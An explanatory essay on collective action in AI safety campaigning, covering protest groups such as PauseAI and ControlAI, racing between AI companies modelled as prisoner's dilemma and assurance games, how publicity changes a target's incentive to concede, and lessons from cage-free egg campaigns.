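# Collective action in AI safety campaigns, and how publicity changes what their targets do

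## Who campaigns for AI safety, and why acting together is hard

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of it. Much of that effort is research, but some is campaigning, in which people and organisations try to change what a company, an official or a legislature (the campaign's target) does about the risks. What the campaign asks the target to do is its demand. The usual targets are the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of others), and the lawmakers who could regulate them. Demands range from publishing a safety report on time to halting the training of more powerful models.

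### From inside work to public campaigns

For years, people who worried about AI worked mostly out of public view, arguing for caution from research jobs at AI companies or from positions in government and think tanks. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025), an article in the online AI publication Transformer, credits this "inside game" with several results, including the transparency rules in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The Trump administration later rescinded the order.

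Public campaigning grew from 2023. That March, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and in May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a statement on AI risk that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed. New groups followed, and Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (2025) describes the main ones. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 to demand a temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems. Its best-known branches are PauseAI US and PauseAI UK. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started Stop AI in 2024. PauseAI says they did so because it would not let them break the law. Stop AI's members have since blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. ControlAI, also founded in 2023, lobbies politicians and does not hold demonstrations. It has persuaded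 members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on the risk of human extinction.

Two other protest groups are newer. Pull the Plug, which began in Britain at the end of 2025, wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* (2026). The former AI researcher Michael Trazzi leads Stop the AI Race, whose one demand is that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing if every other major company credibly does the same, according to the Financial Express's *Stop AI Race* (2026).

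Other campaigners rarely march. Watchdogs such as the Midas Project compare what AI companies promised with what they did. Policy groups such as Encode AI press for legislation and standards. The companies' employees also sometimes speak up together. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Encode AI and another nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, helped organise it.

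PauseAI's protests have grown quickly. One in London in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people, a joint march with Pull the Plug in February 2026 drew about 300, and PauseAI UK's march on November 21 drew roughly 1,000, according to ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026). These crowds are still tiny compared with public support for regulation. In a recent survey of the British public by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, 72% of respondents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Wanting some regulation is very different from wanting a pause, but even among people who agree with a campaign, very few do anything for it, and social scientists have a well-developed explanation of why.

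### Free riding among campaigners

A safer AI industry would protect everyone, including people who never marched for it. Economists call such a benefit a public good, meaning that once one member of a group has it, nobody can practicably keep it from the others. This invites free riding, which means enjoying a benefit while leaving the effort and expense to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem* recounts how the philosopher David Hume described the problem in the eighteenth century. Hume argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail without him, but that a thousand neighbours cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

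The economist Mancur Olson turned this observation into a theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which challenged the assumption that people with a common interest will naturally act on it. In his theory, a member of a group has reason to pay for a public good alone if that member's share of the group's gain exceeds the whole cost. Suppose a new rule would be worth $1 million to a group and the campaign to win it would cost $100,000. In a group of five equal members, each would gain $200,000, so any one of them would do better to fund the campaign alone than to go without the rule. In a group of a hundred, each would gain $10,000, so nobody would fund it alone.

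If one of the hundred members instead receives half the total gain, that member gains $500,000 and still comes out well ahead after paying for the campaign, while the other ninety-nine contribute nothing. Olson called this pattern the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The group gets its rule, but usually a weaker one than it would want, because the large member stops paying once further improvements are worth less to that member than they cost.

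Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough to pay for everything alone. In an "intermediate" group, nobody gains that much, but members are few enough to notice who contributes, so they may or may not reach an agreement. In a "latent" group, which is large, one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone else. Olson expected latent groups to achieve nothing without coercion or "selective incentives", which reward or penalise people according to whether they contribute. Trade unions, for example, made membership a condition of the job, and American farm organisations sold members cheap insurance. An AI protest group has few such incentives to offer beyond companionship and a sense of having done the right thing.

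Olson's theory predicts that the marches should hardly exist, but he saw where it was weak. He wrote that it was "not at all sufficient" for philanthropic lobbies, whose supporters act for somebody else's benefit, and many AI campaigners would describe themselves that way. He also allowed, in a footnote about utopian movements, that if people expect an immense benefit, even a tiny share of it, or a tiny increase in its likelihood, can be worth one person's effort. The same reasoning applies to averting an immense loss. Somebody who thinks AI may kill everyone therefore has a self-interested reason to march, while somebody who expects a few lost jobs does not. That would help explain why people with the darkest forecasts were so prominent among the first protesters.

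The sociologist Pamela Oliver went further in criticizing Olson. In a paper on the paradox of group size, she pointed to empirical findings that large groups often act more than small ones, which makes sense because they have more resources and more potential contributors. This applies most strongly when the cost of a campaign does not rise with the number of people who benefit. An open letter costs about the same to publish whether it protects a thousand people or a billion, and a billion people are more likely to include someone willing to write it. Olson's claim that size alone prevents a group from acting is therefore too strong. His account of uneven burdens holds up better in AI safety, where the field relies on one main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and public advocacy has been short of money.

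### The same problem among companies

Free riding is one form of a collective action problem, in which all members of a group would gain if enough of them acted, but each has reason not to act alone. Campaigners face this problem when they divide up money and work. The companies they campaign against face it too, but their contribution would be restraint. Pacing the Frontier says that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself.

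Three researchers then at OpenAI set out the reasoning much earlier, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). A responsible developer tests its systems longer, delays some releases and abandons some projects. If the first company to market wins the most, those delays are expensive. So one company cuts its safety work to get ahead, and its rivals cut theirs to catch up. The companies end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but all of them are selling riskier systems than they would have liked.

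Drug companies also profit from speed, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability law and informed customers, which make unsafe products costly to the seller. They judged all three weaker for AI. Buyers cannot easily tell how safe a model is, and much of the harm may affect people who are not customers. The researchers also conceded that their argument requires at least a moderate advantage to being first. In some industries latecomers do better, which weakens the pressure to cut corners.

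Two tables show the payoffs to companies A and B, which each choose between holding back (spending the time that safety requires) and racing. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better. The first table shows a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both hold back than if both race.

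| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

The second game is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if and only if it expects the other to. It differs from the first game only in the payoff for racing alone, which falls from 4 to 2. A company might see its situation this way if it thought a disaster caused by its own haste would ruin it along with everyone else.

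| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A should do whatever B does, holding back if B holds back (3 against 2) and racing if B races (1 against 0). Both outcomes are stable, so if each company doubts the other, they can get stuck in a race that neither wants.

This is why information about intentions can solve the second game, the assurance game, but not the first, the prisoner's dilemma. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. In the assurance game, A expects 3*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, from racing. Holding back is better once *p* exceeds one half, so credible news about B's plans can change what A does. In the prisoner's dilemma, A expects 3*p* from holding back and 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, from racing. Racing is better by one point at every value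 of *p*, so A gains by racing even when certain that B will hold back.

John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, had the informational route in mind when he signed the employees' statement, writing that it "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge helps in an assurance game because A must be confident about B, whose choice depends on what B believes about A.

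Getting companies out of a prisoner's dilemma requires a change in the payoffs. Suppose a legislature fines any company that races, and the fine takes two points off its payoff. Racing alone now yields 2 and racing together yields −1, so each company does best by holding back whatever its rival does. This is one reason campaigners who start by targeting companies so often end up lobbying lawmakers. Repetition can also help. Askell and colleagues note that when the same companies meet repeatedly, the prospect of retaliation makes cheating less attractive, and the dilemma may come to resemble an assurance game.

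### Five factors that favour cooperation

Their general rule is the same comparison with letters in place of numbers. A company should cooperate when, given how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate, it expects a higher payoff from cooperating than from defecting. Five things can change this decision, and the assurance game above shows how much each matters. The last column shows how likely B must be to hold back before A will do the same.

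| Factor | Example of a change in the assurance game | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| High Trust | None; A becomes more confident about B | above 1/2 |
| Shared Upside | Holding back together yields 4, up from 3 | above 1/3 |
| Low Exposure | Holding back alone yields 0.5, up from 0 | above 1/3 |
| Low Advantage | Racing alone yields 1, down from 2 | above 1/3 |
| Shared Downside | Racing together yields 0.5, down from 1 | above 1/3 |

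When customers pay more for safe products, companies gain more from all being careful, and a company that is careful alone risks less. Fines and lawsuits reduce the advantage of racing. These factors also affect one another. A company that sees its rival's incentives improve has reason to trust it more, and one that shows distrust makes its rival distrustful too. Askell and colleagues conclude that being open about plans and conduct can make cooperation more likely.

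The scheme is simpler than the industry. Its inventors point out that care comes in degrees, that a company may neglect safety without ever deciding to, and that outsiders may be unable to tell whether it has kept an agreement. Their examples of self-regulation in other industries suggest that the last problem is serious. Observers generally rate the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another, above Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, probably because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear programme and impose sanctions. Cooperation between companies is also not always desirable. A price war is a collective action problem for sellers but benefits their customers, so antitrust law forbids firms to solve it by cooperating.

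Researchers disagree about which of the two games AI developers are in. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the prisoner's dilemma as the model behind the case for racing to human-level AI, then argues that racing is not in a racer's own interest. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race between states to build superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a "trust dilemma", because its dangers threaten the winner too.

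In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show that whether firms race or cooperate can depend on the size of the danger. In their model, two firms that care only about profit each choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, a pattern in which neither firm gains by changing course alone. If the risk is high, the only equilibrium is "pacing", in which firms that are level with each other and with safety research advance no faster than the research does. At intermediate risk, either pattern can be an equilibrium, much as in the assurance game.

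Real companies do not know the true risk and disagree about it, so a cautious company may believe it is in an assurance game while its rival behaves as if in a prisoner's dilemma. Pacing also became harder to sustain when Fudenberg and Koh let each firm hide its newest capabilities until release, because a firm that stopped cooperating could build a larger lead before its rival could respond.

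## How publicity changes what a target gains by giving way

Rival companies find restraint harder to sustain when they keep secrets from each other, but a campaign can find restraint easier to win when it deals with its target in private. A company that publicly refuses a safety demand looks careless to customers, employees and lawmakers, but if it publicly agrees, it may look easy for outsiders to push around. Publicity makes both responses more damaging to the company's reputation, so it can help or hurt a campaign.

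### A model of one company and one demand

Suppose a company gives way when it would lose less by doing so than by refusing, counting both what it loses by doing what the campaign asks and anything it loses by being seen to give way. Suppose also that it would lose 4 units by doing what the campaign asks, in whatever unit it uses to weigh money, time and reputation. It would lose 3 by refusing in private, which would annoy the campaigners and perhaps some employees, and 9 by refusing in public. These numbers are invented, and the real ones would be hard to measure.

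| Setting | Cost of giving way | Cost of refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, with no threat of publicity | 4 | 3 | Refuses |
| Public, being seen to give way adds 2 | 6 | 9 | Gives way |
| Public, being seen to give way adds 6 | 10 | 9 | Refuses |

If a company loses 4 by complying with a campaign and 3 by refusing in private talks, where the campaign has nothing to threaten, it does better to refuse. Refusing in public loses it 9, but complying in public adds a loss from being seen to give way. If that added loss is 2, the company loses 6 in total by complying, so it does better to comply. If the added loss is 6, the total is 10, so the company holds out. The break-even point is an added loss of 5, the difference between public refusal (9) and compliance (4).

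A company that would lose 6 may still give way in private. Suppose the campaigners make their demand quietly, and the company thinks refusing will lead to a public campaign with probability *q*. It then expects to lose 3(1 − *q*) + 9*q*, or 3 + 6*q*, if it refuses. It would lose 4 by complying privately, so it gives way if *q* exceeds one in six, even when it thinks the campaign probably won't happen.

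A company that minds publicity less needs a stronger private threat to make it give way. If being seen to give way adds only 2 to the loss of 4 from giving way in private, the company can refuse now, wait to see whether a campaign appears, and give way then at a loss of 6. If *q* is the probability of a campaign, refusing in private has an expected loss of 3(1 − *q*) + 6*q*, or 3 + 3*q*, which exceeds 4 only when *q* is more than one in three. The fear of being seen to give way, which makes public pressure fail, also makes the private threat effective.

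The political scientist Shuhei Kurizaki reached a similar result for states. Earlier theories held that leaders must make threats in public to be believed, because public threats are harder to back down from. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) models a crisis in which the leader who receives the threat also has a domestic audience. It shows that a private threat, though less credible, can be as compelling as a fully credible public one, because it lets that leader yield without losing support at home. The paper's example is the dispute over Alaska's boundary with Canada. Robert Trager points out in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* that the argument is consistent with the threatened side believing there is only some chance that the threat is real. In the numbers above, that chance is one in six.

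Even a one-in-six chance that the threat will come true may be hard to reach. If the company would rather pay 9 than 10, the public campaign will fail, and the campaigners will have spent their money for nothing. A company that works this out may decide that the campaigners are bluffing. Trager's own theory suggests that they could look more serious by asking for a lot. A state that makes a large demand risks losing a smaller concession that it could have had, so the demand is evidence of how much it cares. But a larger demand also costs the target more to meet. If compliance cost 8 instead of 4, the private threat would have to be more than five-sixths likely to come true.

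Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, assume that activists carry out their threats to build a reputation with other targets. Activists usually run many more campaigns than any one company faces, so they have more chances to build one. Baron and Diermeier's main example is the Rainforest Action Network, an American environmental group. It campaigned against two Mitsubishi companies over tropical timber for eight years, although it was evident early on that the campaign would probably change little. When the group turned to the home improvement chain Lowe's, the larger Home Depot had already agreed to phase out wood from old-growth forests. Lowe's accepted the group's demands before it had run any advertisements.

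### The price of being seen to give way

A bargainer may deliberately set up a penalty for giving way. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that bargaining power often comes from limiting one's own choices. In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

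Schelling observed that negotiators often use public statements to stir up opinion at home so that they cannot make concessions. A chief executive who declares that activists will never set the company's release dates puts some reputation at risk, which makes every later concession more damaging. Campaigners bind themselves too, since a demand they have announced to a crowd is hard to scale back. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* (2026) cites many experiments in which citizens disapproved of their own leader for backing down in a crisis, and a movement's members may feel the same way about their leaders.

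Publicity can harden negotiators' positions without anyone planning it. In *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004), the political scientist David Stasavage considered negotiators who want to seem loyal to the people they represent. When those people can watch, negotiators have reason to take harder positions than they privately think wise, and talks are more likely to break down. Closing the doors reduces this posturing, but it also makes it harder for the people outside to tell whether their representative has served them well. In a dispute over AI safety, this applies both to the executive, who has investors and staff to satisfy, and to the campaign's leader, who has members and donors.

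Negotiations may also stay private even when meetings are public. *Negotiating with your mouth full*, which draws on records of negotiations in the Council of the European Union from 1990 to 2019, argues that making formal meetings public gives negotiators an incentive to move sensitive business into informal settings, such as the breaks between sessions.

A company can also gain from being seen to give way. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a campaign consists of a demand, a reward for meeting it and a harm for refusing. The target concedes if the profit it would lose by complying is no greater than the reward and the harm added together. This is almost the same inequality as before, except that being seen to give way now brings a benefit, such as public praise, a seal of approval or a promise that the activists will leave the company alone. In the earlier example, if the company gained 1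 from praise, complying publicly would cost it 3, compared with 4 for complying privately.

Campaigns nevertheless rely mostly on harm, and Baron and Diermeier offer several reasons. One is that praise may not move customers much. Another is that activists have to deliver the reward only if the target gives way, and the harm only if it refuses, so the more likely it is to give way, the less likely they are to have to carry out the threat. In their worked example, if reward and harm take the same resources to deliver and the target has an 80% chance of yielding, the best campaign threatens four times as much harm as it offers in reward.

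Companies that seem likely to listen attract the harshest campaigns. The Rainforest Action Network chose Ford for its climate campaign over General Motors, which had opposed climate measures more strongly. It did so partly because Ford's chairman, Bill Ford, seemed sympathetic to environmental causes, though Ford also had a better-known brand and poor fuel economy. If sympathy attracts campaigns, a company has reason to hide it. Baron and Diermeier show that a "soft" company may imitate a "hard" one, for instance by fighting regulators and shareholder resolutions, so that activists expect less from it. The prospect of a campaign can therefore make a fairly cooperative company behave worse before activists have asked it for anything.

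A company that has given way may become an ally out of self-interest, because it now bears a cost that its rivals do not. Citigroup resisted the Rainforest Action Network's demands about the projects it financed for three years. After it conceded, its chief executive, Charles Prince, offered to call Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, the group's next two targets, and urge them to change too. The group accepted. Bank of America conceded immediately, and JP Morgan Chase after a year.

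### If giving way does not end the campaign

The one-in-six threshold depends above all on the assumption that yielding prevents the public campaign. Suppose the campaigners may attack anyway, with probability *s*, and that an attack costs the company 6 whether or not it has complied. Giving way in private now costs 4 + 6*s*, while refusing still costs 3 + 6*q*. The company yields only if *q* exceeds *s* by more than one-sixth, so campaigners who are certain to attack either way give it no reason to yield.

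Schelling made the same point about military threats in *The Diplomacy of Violence*. The victim has to know what the other side wants, and the harm has to depend on what the victim does. A threat therefore needs an assurance, stated or implied, that compliance will avert the harm.

Activists may find it harder to promise restraint than to threaten a campaign. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a company can sometimes prevent a campaign by improving its practices first. If the activists can commit to leaving it alone afterwards, less than half of the change they would have demanded can be enough, because they save the expense of campaigning. If they can't commit, they accept the improvement and raise their demand by the same amount. Companies foresee this and don't improve. The activists' inability to commit also gives a target reason to fight a campaign once it has started, since giving in would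 only bring the largest demand the activists could enforce. Activists who can promise not to take advantage of a target that gives in ask for less, but a responsive target accepts immediately.

One group also cannot promise on behalf of another. ControlAI might settle with an AI company, and Stop AI could still block the company's doors the next morning. Companies may also worry that a concession will signal weakness to every other campaign, which is the usual argument against appeasing an aggressor. *Rational Appeasement* (Treisman, 2004) shows that this argument does not always hold. A state with several challengers and limited resources may do best to yield to one and save its strength to deter the others. Similarly, an AI company facing lawsuits, regulators and protesters might settle the dispute that required the smallest concession, even if doing so encouraged a few more demands.

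Private deals can also leak. If being seen to give way adds a loss of 6 and the company expects a one-in-four chance of a leak, its expected loss from complying rises from 4 to 5.5. For the company to comply, the threat of publicity must then be more than five-twelfths likely to come true, up from one-sixth. A promise that nobody else knows about is also easy to break. A company that agrees and then does nothing loses much less than the 4 the model assumes for complying, so campaigners need some way to check.

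A company can meet some demands only in public. Publishing a safety report is one example, and Stop the AI Race asks executives to commit publicly to a conditional pause. Campaigners can still negotiate such steps in private and let the company announce them as its own idea, which may spare it most of the embarrassment of giving way.

### Punishing companies that tell half the story

So far the target has had two choices, but a company can also do only part of what campaigners want. Campaigners must then decide whether to reward it for that part or punish it for the rest. The economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell studied a version of this problem in which the good behaviour is disclosure.

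Lyon and Maxwell (2011) begin *Greenwash* with an apparent injustice. BP talked often about its efforts against global warming, and activists gave it a mock award for greenwash at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg. Activists focused less on Exxon, which had for years been among the loudest sceptics of climate change. Lyon and Maxwell define greenwash as publicising good environmental or social results while withholding bad ones, to look better than the full record justifies.

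In their model, a company runs two projects. Each may succeed or fail, and managers may or may not learn the result before they report to the public. They cannot lie, but they can omit results. If they report one success and nothing about the other project, an activist investigates and, with some probability, finds a hidden failure and punishes the company. A company that knows it has one success and one failure can report both, report only the success, or say nothing.

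The table puts illustrative numbers into the model. A success adds 1 to the company's value, a failure adds nothing, and managers have a 50% chance of learning each result in time. Each project has a 90% chance of success at the strong company and a 20% chance at the weak one. The entries show what investors think the company is worth after each report, minus any expected penalty.

| Report | Strong company, no penalty | Strong company, penalty 0.5 | Weak company, no penalty | Weak company, penalty 0.5 |
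|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success and failure | 1.00 | **1.00** | 1.00 | **1.00** |
| Success only | 1.82 | 1.40 | 1.11 | 0.70 |
| Nothing | 1.64 | 1.55 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Without a penalty, both companies report only the success. The penalty of 0.5 lowers that row by slightly less than 0.5, because investors put more trust in a boast that could be punished. With the penalty, the weak company does best by reporting everything. Investors expected little of it, so it needs credit for its success, and silence would look terrible. The strong company goes quiet, because investors already assume it is doing well and take its silence to mean it has no results yet. Lyon and Maxwell say that such companies "clam up", so a campaign against greenwash always reduces greenwash but can leave the public knowing less.

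The cited evidence is better for the weak company's response than for staying quiet. One study found that firms in environmentally sensitive industries, such as oil and utilities, were more likely than others to disclose their carbon emissions after shareholders filed resolutions against them. Another found that major oil companies, on average, doubled the space they gave to environmental matters in their annual reports after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989. The evidence that companies stay quiet consists mainly of interviews in which managers admitted that they avoided publicising good works for fear of looking self-serving.

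Research on thousands of companies based in 46 countries, reported on an LSE blog (2016), identified scrutiny from civil society as a key influence on whether companies disclosed selectively. That fits the model, but it does not show whether pressure makes companies more open, because a company can also avoid selective disclosure by disclosing nothing.

Silence works only while outsiders can believe managers do not know their results. As the chance that managers know approaches certainty, Lyon and Maxwell's strong company moves to full disclosure too, because investors begin to read silence as bad news. Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a case for policies that encourage companies to install environmental monitoring systems. An AI equivalent might be a rule requiring companies to test new models for dangerous abilities. Even if companies did not have to publish the results, everyone would know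 the results existed.

### The 2023 advertisements against responsible scaling policies

AI campaigners met this problem early. A responsible scaling policy sets out which dangerous abilities an AI company will test its models for, and which safeguards it must have before it builds or releases more powerful ones. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. ControlAI formed in October to stop such policies from being endorsed at the AI Safety Summit, where governments and AI companies met that November at Bletchley Park in England. ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* argued that the policies looked cautious but would let companies make AI more powerful without limits or guardrails, even though the companies themselves admitted a 10–25% chance that it would wipe out humanity.

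ControlAI sent a truck with a video screen around Parliament Square in London. The video showed Sam Altman saying that the bad case for advanced AI was "lights out for all of us", and the safety researcher Paul Christiano putting the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20%. The slogan on the back was "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control". People in the AI safety community argued about whether the video attacked Christiano or simply quoted him.

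Tyler Johnston, who had worked on animal welfare campaigns and later founded the Midas Project, argued in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* (2023) that the advertisements punished two things campaigners should want: leaders speaking openly about catastrophic risk, and companies adopting safety policies, even inadequate ones. Executives have reason to stop giving warnings if a hostile campaign turns them into soundbites, and companies have reason not to publish a weak policy if it draws more criticism than having none. Lawmakers' attention also falls on the people who admit the danger rather than on those who keep quiet.

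Johnston's counterexample was the fast-food chain Popeyes. When it promised to improve conditions for the chickens it buys, the charity Mercy For Animals publicly commended it. Johnston wrote that the charity presumably did not think the abuse was over, but was showing Popeyes and its competitors that companies that moved ahead of the rest would get praise and the others would get pressure. If the charity had responded with a bigger demand, the companies would have learned that they would be punished for making progress.

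The activist in Lyon and Maxwell's model punishes only companies that hide bad news. The advertisements went further, because an executive who says that AI could kill everyone has disclosed the bad news. If the 0.5 penalty also applied to full disclosure, the weak company would get 0.50 for reporting everything and 0.61 for reporting only its success, so it would go back to greenwashing. The comparison is loose, because a forecast of catastrophe is not a test result. But it supports Johnston's worry, since candour loses its advantage when campaigners penalise it along with spin.

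Johnston's readers raised several objections. One replied that the public has a right to know when people building a technology think it may be catastrophic, and would reasonably ask why they are building it at all. Johnston agreed that the public should know, but thought the campaign was also meant to punish a particular company for its policy. He compared the situation to a repeated game, in which each side should cooperate when the other does and retaliate only when it does not. The same reader, who shared most of his concerns, answered that in ControlAI's view the companies were already defecting by building systems they knew to be unsafe.

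Another reader saw almost no risk that AI leaders would go quiet, because they would lose control of the public conversation to somebody else. This reader wanted more praise and more criticism, perhaps from different organisations, and cited the radical flank effect, in which a movement's confrontational groups change support for its moderate ones. Johnston replied that extreme action on an issue might make moderate reform more acceptable, but this didn't imply that attacking the reform itself would help. He said that animal activists who called cage-free eggs a scam had only strengthened the myth that the change was meaningless. The reader retracted the earlier comment and concluded that campaigners should praise a small improvement, or say nothing about it, and then push harder.

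If the companies were the target, Johnston had the stronger argument. But ControlAI's account suggests that it was mainly trying to change what governments did. A scaling policy could make matters worse if ministers treated it as a substitute for regulation. A critic quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #35* (2023) had a similar worry: if the people writing such policies never say that stopping would be ideal, influential people may not realise that stopping is an option, which makes it less likely. Campaigners who agree might knowingly accept less candour from companies in order to prevent governments from endorsing the policies. ControlAI could also have attacked the policies without using anyone's candid warnings to do so.

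ControlAI claims to have succeeded, saying that the summit's communiqué did not endorse scaling policies and that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, declined to use the term even when asked to. It offers no evidence that its advertisements were the reason. The government also remained interested in the policies themselves. Mowshowitz's *On the UK Summit* (2023) describes a push for the major AI companies to supply safety policies, with which all the biggest companies complied, "even Meta". So the advertisements did not frighten them into silence that autumn. This is weak evidence against Johnston, because his warning was about whether executives would keep speaking freely in the years that followed. The companies also had a separate reason to comply, since any that ignored the push would have stood out at the summit.

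## Private talks backed by a public threat: eggs, shareholders and political prisoners

The charity that praised Popeyes was using a method that animal welfare groups have tried on thousands of food companies. The groups make their demand in private, describe the public campaign they will run if the company refuses, run it if necessary, and thank the company once it agrees. Many of the resulting promises are now due, so researchers can count how many companies kept them. Researchers have also counted the results of private letters from shareholders and of a US government campaign to free political prisoners.

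### How an egg campaign runs

A battery cage is too small for a hen to spread its wings fully. Campaigners against these cages mostly press the companies that buy eggs, such as supermarkets and restaurant chains, rather than the farmers. Farmers seldom change how they house hens unless buyers require it, according to *Tactics In Practice*, an evidence review by Faunalytics, which does research for animal advocates. One large buyer also deals with many farms.

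Campaigns can take years to prepare. *Why Are US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* (Bollard, 2017) describes 15 years of undercover investigations at egg farms, with some of the footage shown on national television news. Over about a decade, campaigners also got to know the decision-makers at large food companies and worked out who at each company already favoured reform. Bollard wrote for Open Philanthropy, which funded the campaigns.

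Open Philanthropy's *How the Open Wing Alliance Has Helped Free Hundreds of Millions* recounts one of the meetings that followed. In September 2016 Aaron Ross of The Humane League, an American charity, visited the French supermarket chain Carrefour on behalf of the Open Wing Alliance, a new international coalition of animal groups. Ross told the executives that if they refused to give up eggs from caged hens, protesters in chicken costumes would turn up at their headquarters and shops, and advertisements would try to make the brand synonymous with animal cruelty. They didn't agree on a deadline at the meeting, but the talks continued, and within a few months Carrefour promised to go entirely cage-free in France. The other leading French retailers soon did the same.

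The involvement of L214, a respected French animal group, made the threat believable in France, where it might have sounded empty coming from an American visitor. L214 already had a relationship with Carrefour and could bring people onto the streets. In the United States, Bollard reports, many companies gave in once campaigners had shown them the campaign plan.

Campaigners can also take steps between a private meeting and a street protest. When a company hesitated or would not meet, the Humane Society of the United States (now Humane World for Animals) filed shareholder resolutions, met with investors and asked friends of the executives to raise the subject, according to Animal Charity Evaluators. Full campaigns added petitions, protests outside shops and advertisements near the company's head office. Brad Pitt and Ryan Gosling wrote letters to some of the most resistant companies.

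The American groups also partly solved the problem that one group cannot make promises for another. Before 2015, several animal groups had asked companies for different things. Most of the major groups then agreed, for the first time, to concentrate on cages, so a company that conceded could expect most of its critics to stop, at least on that issue.

### How many pledges took a public fight

By April 2017 the American campaigns had won pledges from more than 200 companies, including the 25 largest grocers and 16 of the 20 largest fast-food chains. The worldwide total had passed 2,750 companies by February 2026, according to the Open Wing Alliance (2026).

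Ross told Open Philanthropy that negotiation alone had secured the overwhelming majority of the alliance's pledges. EA Forum's *Corporate animal welfare campaigns* cites the same pattern in the records of Chicken Watch, a website that tracks the pledges, and suggests that companies may agree in order to avoid bad publicity.

These counts understate the importance of publicity. Safeway, Kroger, Albertsons and Walmart pledged only after major campaigns, and Bollard ranks their pledges among the biggest wins. Each public fight showed the next company what to expect if it refused, and each pledge gave campaigners leverage over the company's competitors. The companies that settled privately were probably also those that minded the change least. So the high share of private settlements does not show that private requests would have worked without the public campaigns.

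How much the campaigns caused is harder to establish. Faunalytics describes a 2018 review by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, which found that many companies made pledges right after campaigns against them, some announced them jointly with the campaigners, and pledges dried up when campaigning paused. One such pause began in 2011, when the Humane Society agreed with the egg producers' trade association to seek a national law requiring larger cages. The pork and beef industries lobbied against the law, Congress refused to pass it, and the deal collapsed in 2014. Campaigners returned to the food companies, and the first major pledges of the new wave came within months.

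State laws were changing at about the same time. On January 1, 2015, California began requiring more space for hens whose eggs are sold in the state, and ten states now restrict cages or the sale of eggs from caged hens. Bollard is confident that the pledges would not have happened without campaigners, but concedes that much or all of the later success may have been inevitable after the first few. Faunalytics wants a database showing which companies campaigners approached, when and how, because case studies cannot separate the effect of outreach from that of laws or customer demand.

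A study of 44 countries over 13 years, also described by Faunalytics, comes closer. After accounting for legislation, it linked each new corporate pledge to an average rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens living without cages. That rise is small, but companies have made a great many pledges.

### How many companies kept their promises

A cage-free pledge costs a company little until the company carries it out. American producers estimate that cage-free housing costs at least 8% to 19% more than conventional housing, and until 2025 most companies seemed to be paying the difference.

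| Pledges | Date of count | Share fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Cage-free eggs, due by 2023 | April 2024 | 89% |
| Cage-free eggs, due by 2024 | July 2025 | 92% |
| Cage-free eggs, due by 2025 | February 2026 | 64% |
| Better Chicken Commitment, due by 2025 | February 2026 | 6% |

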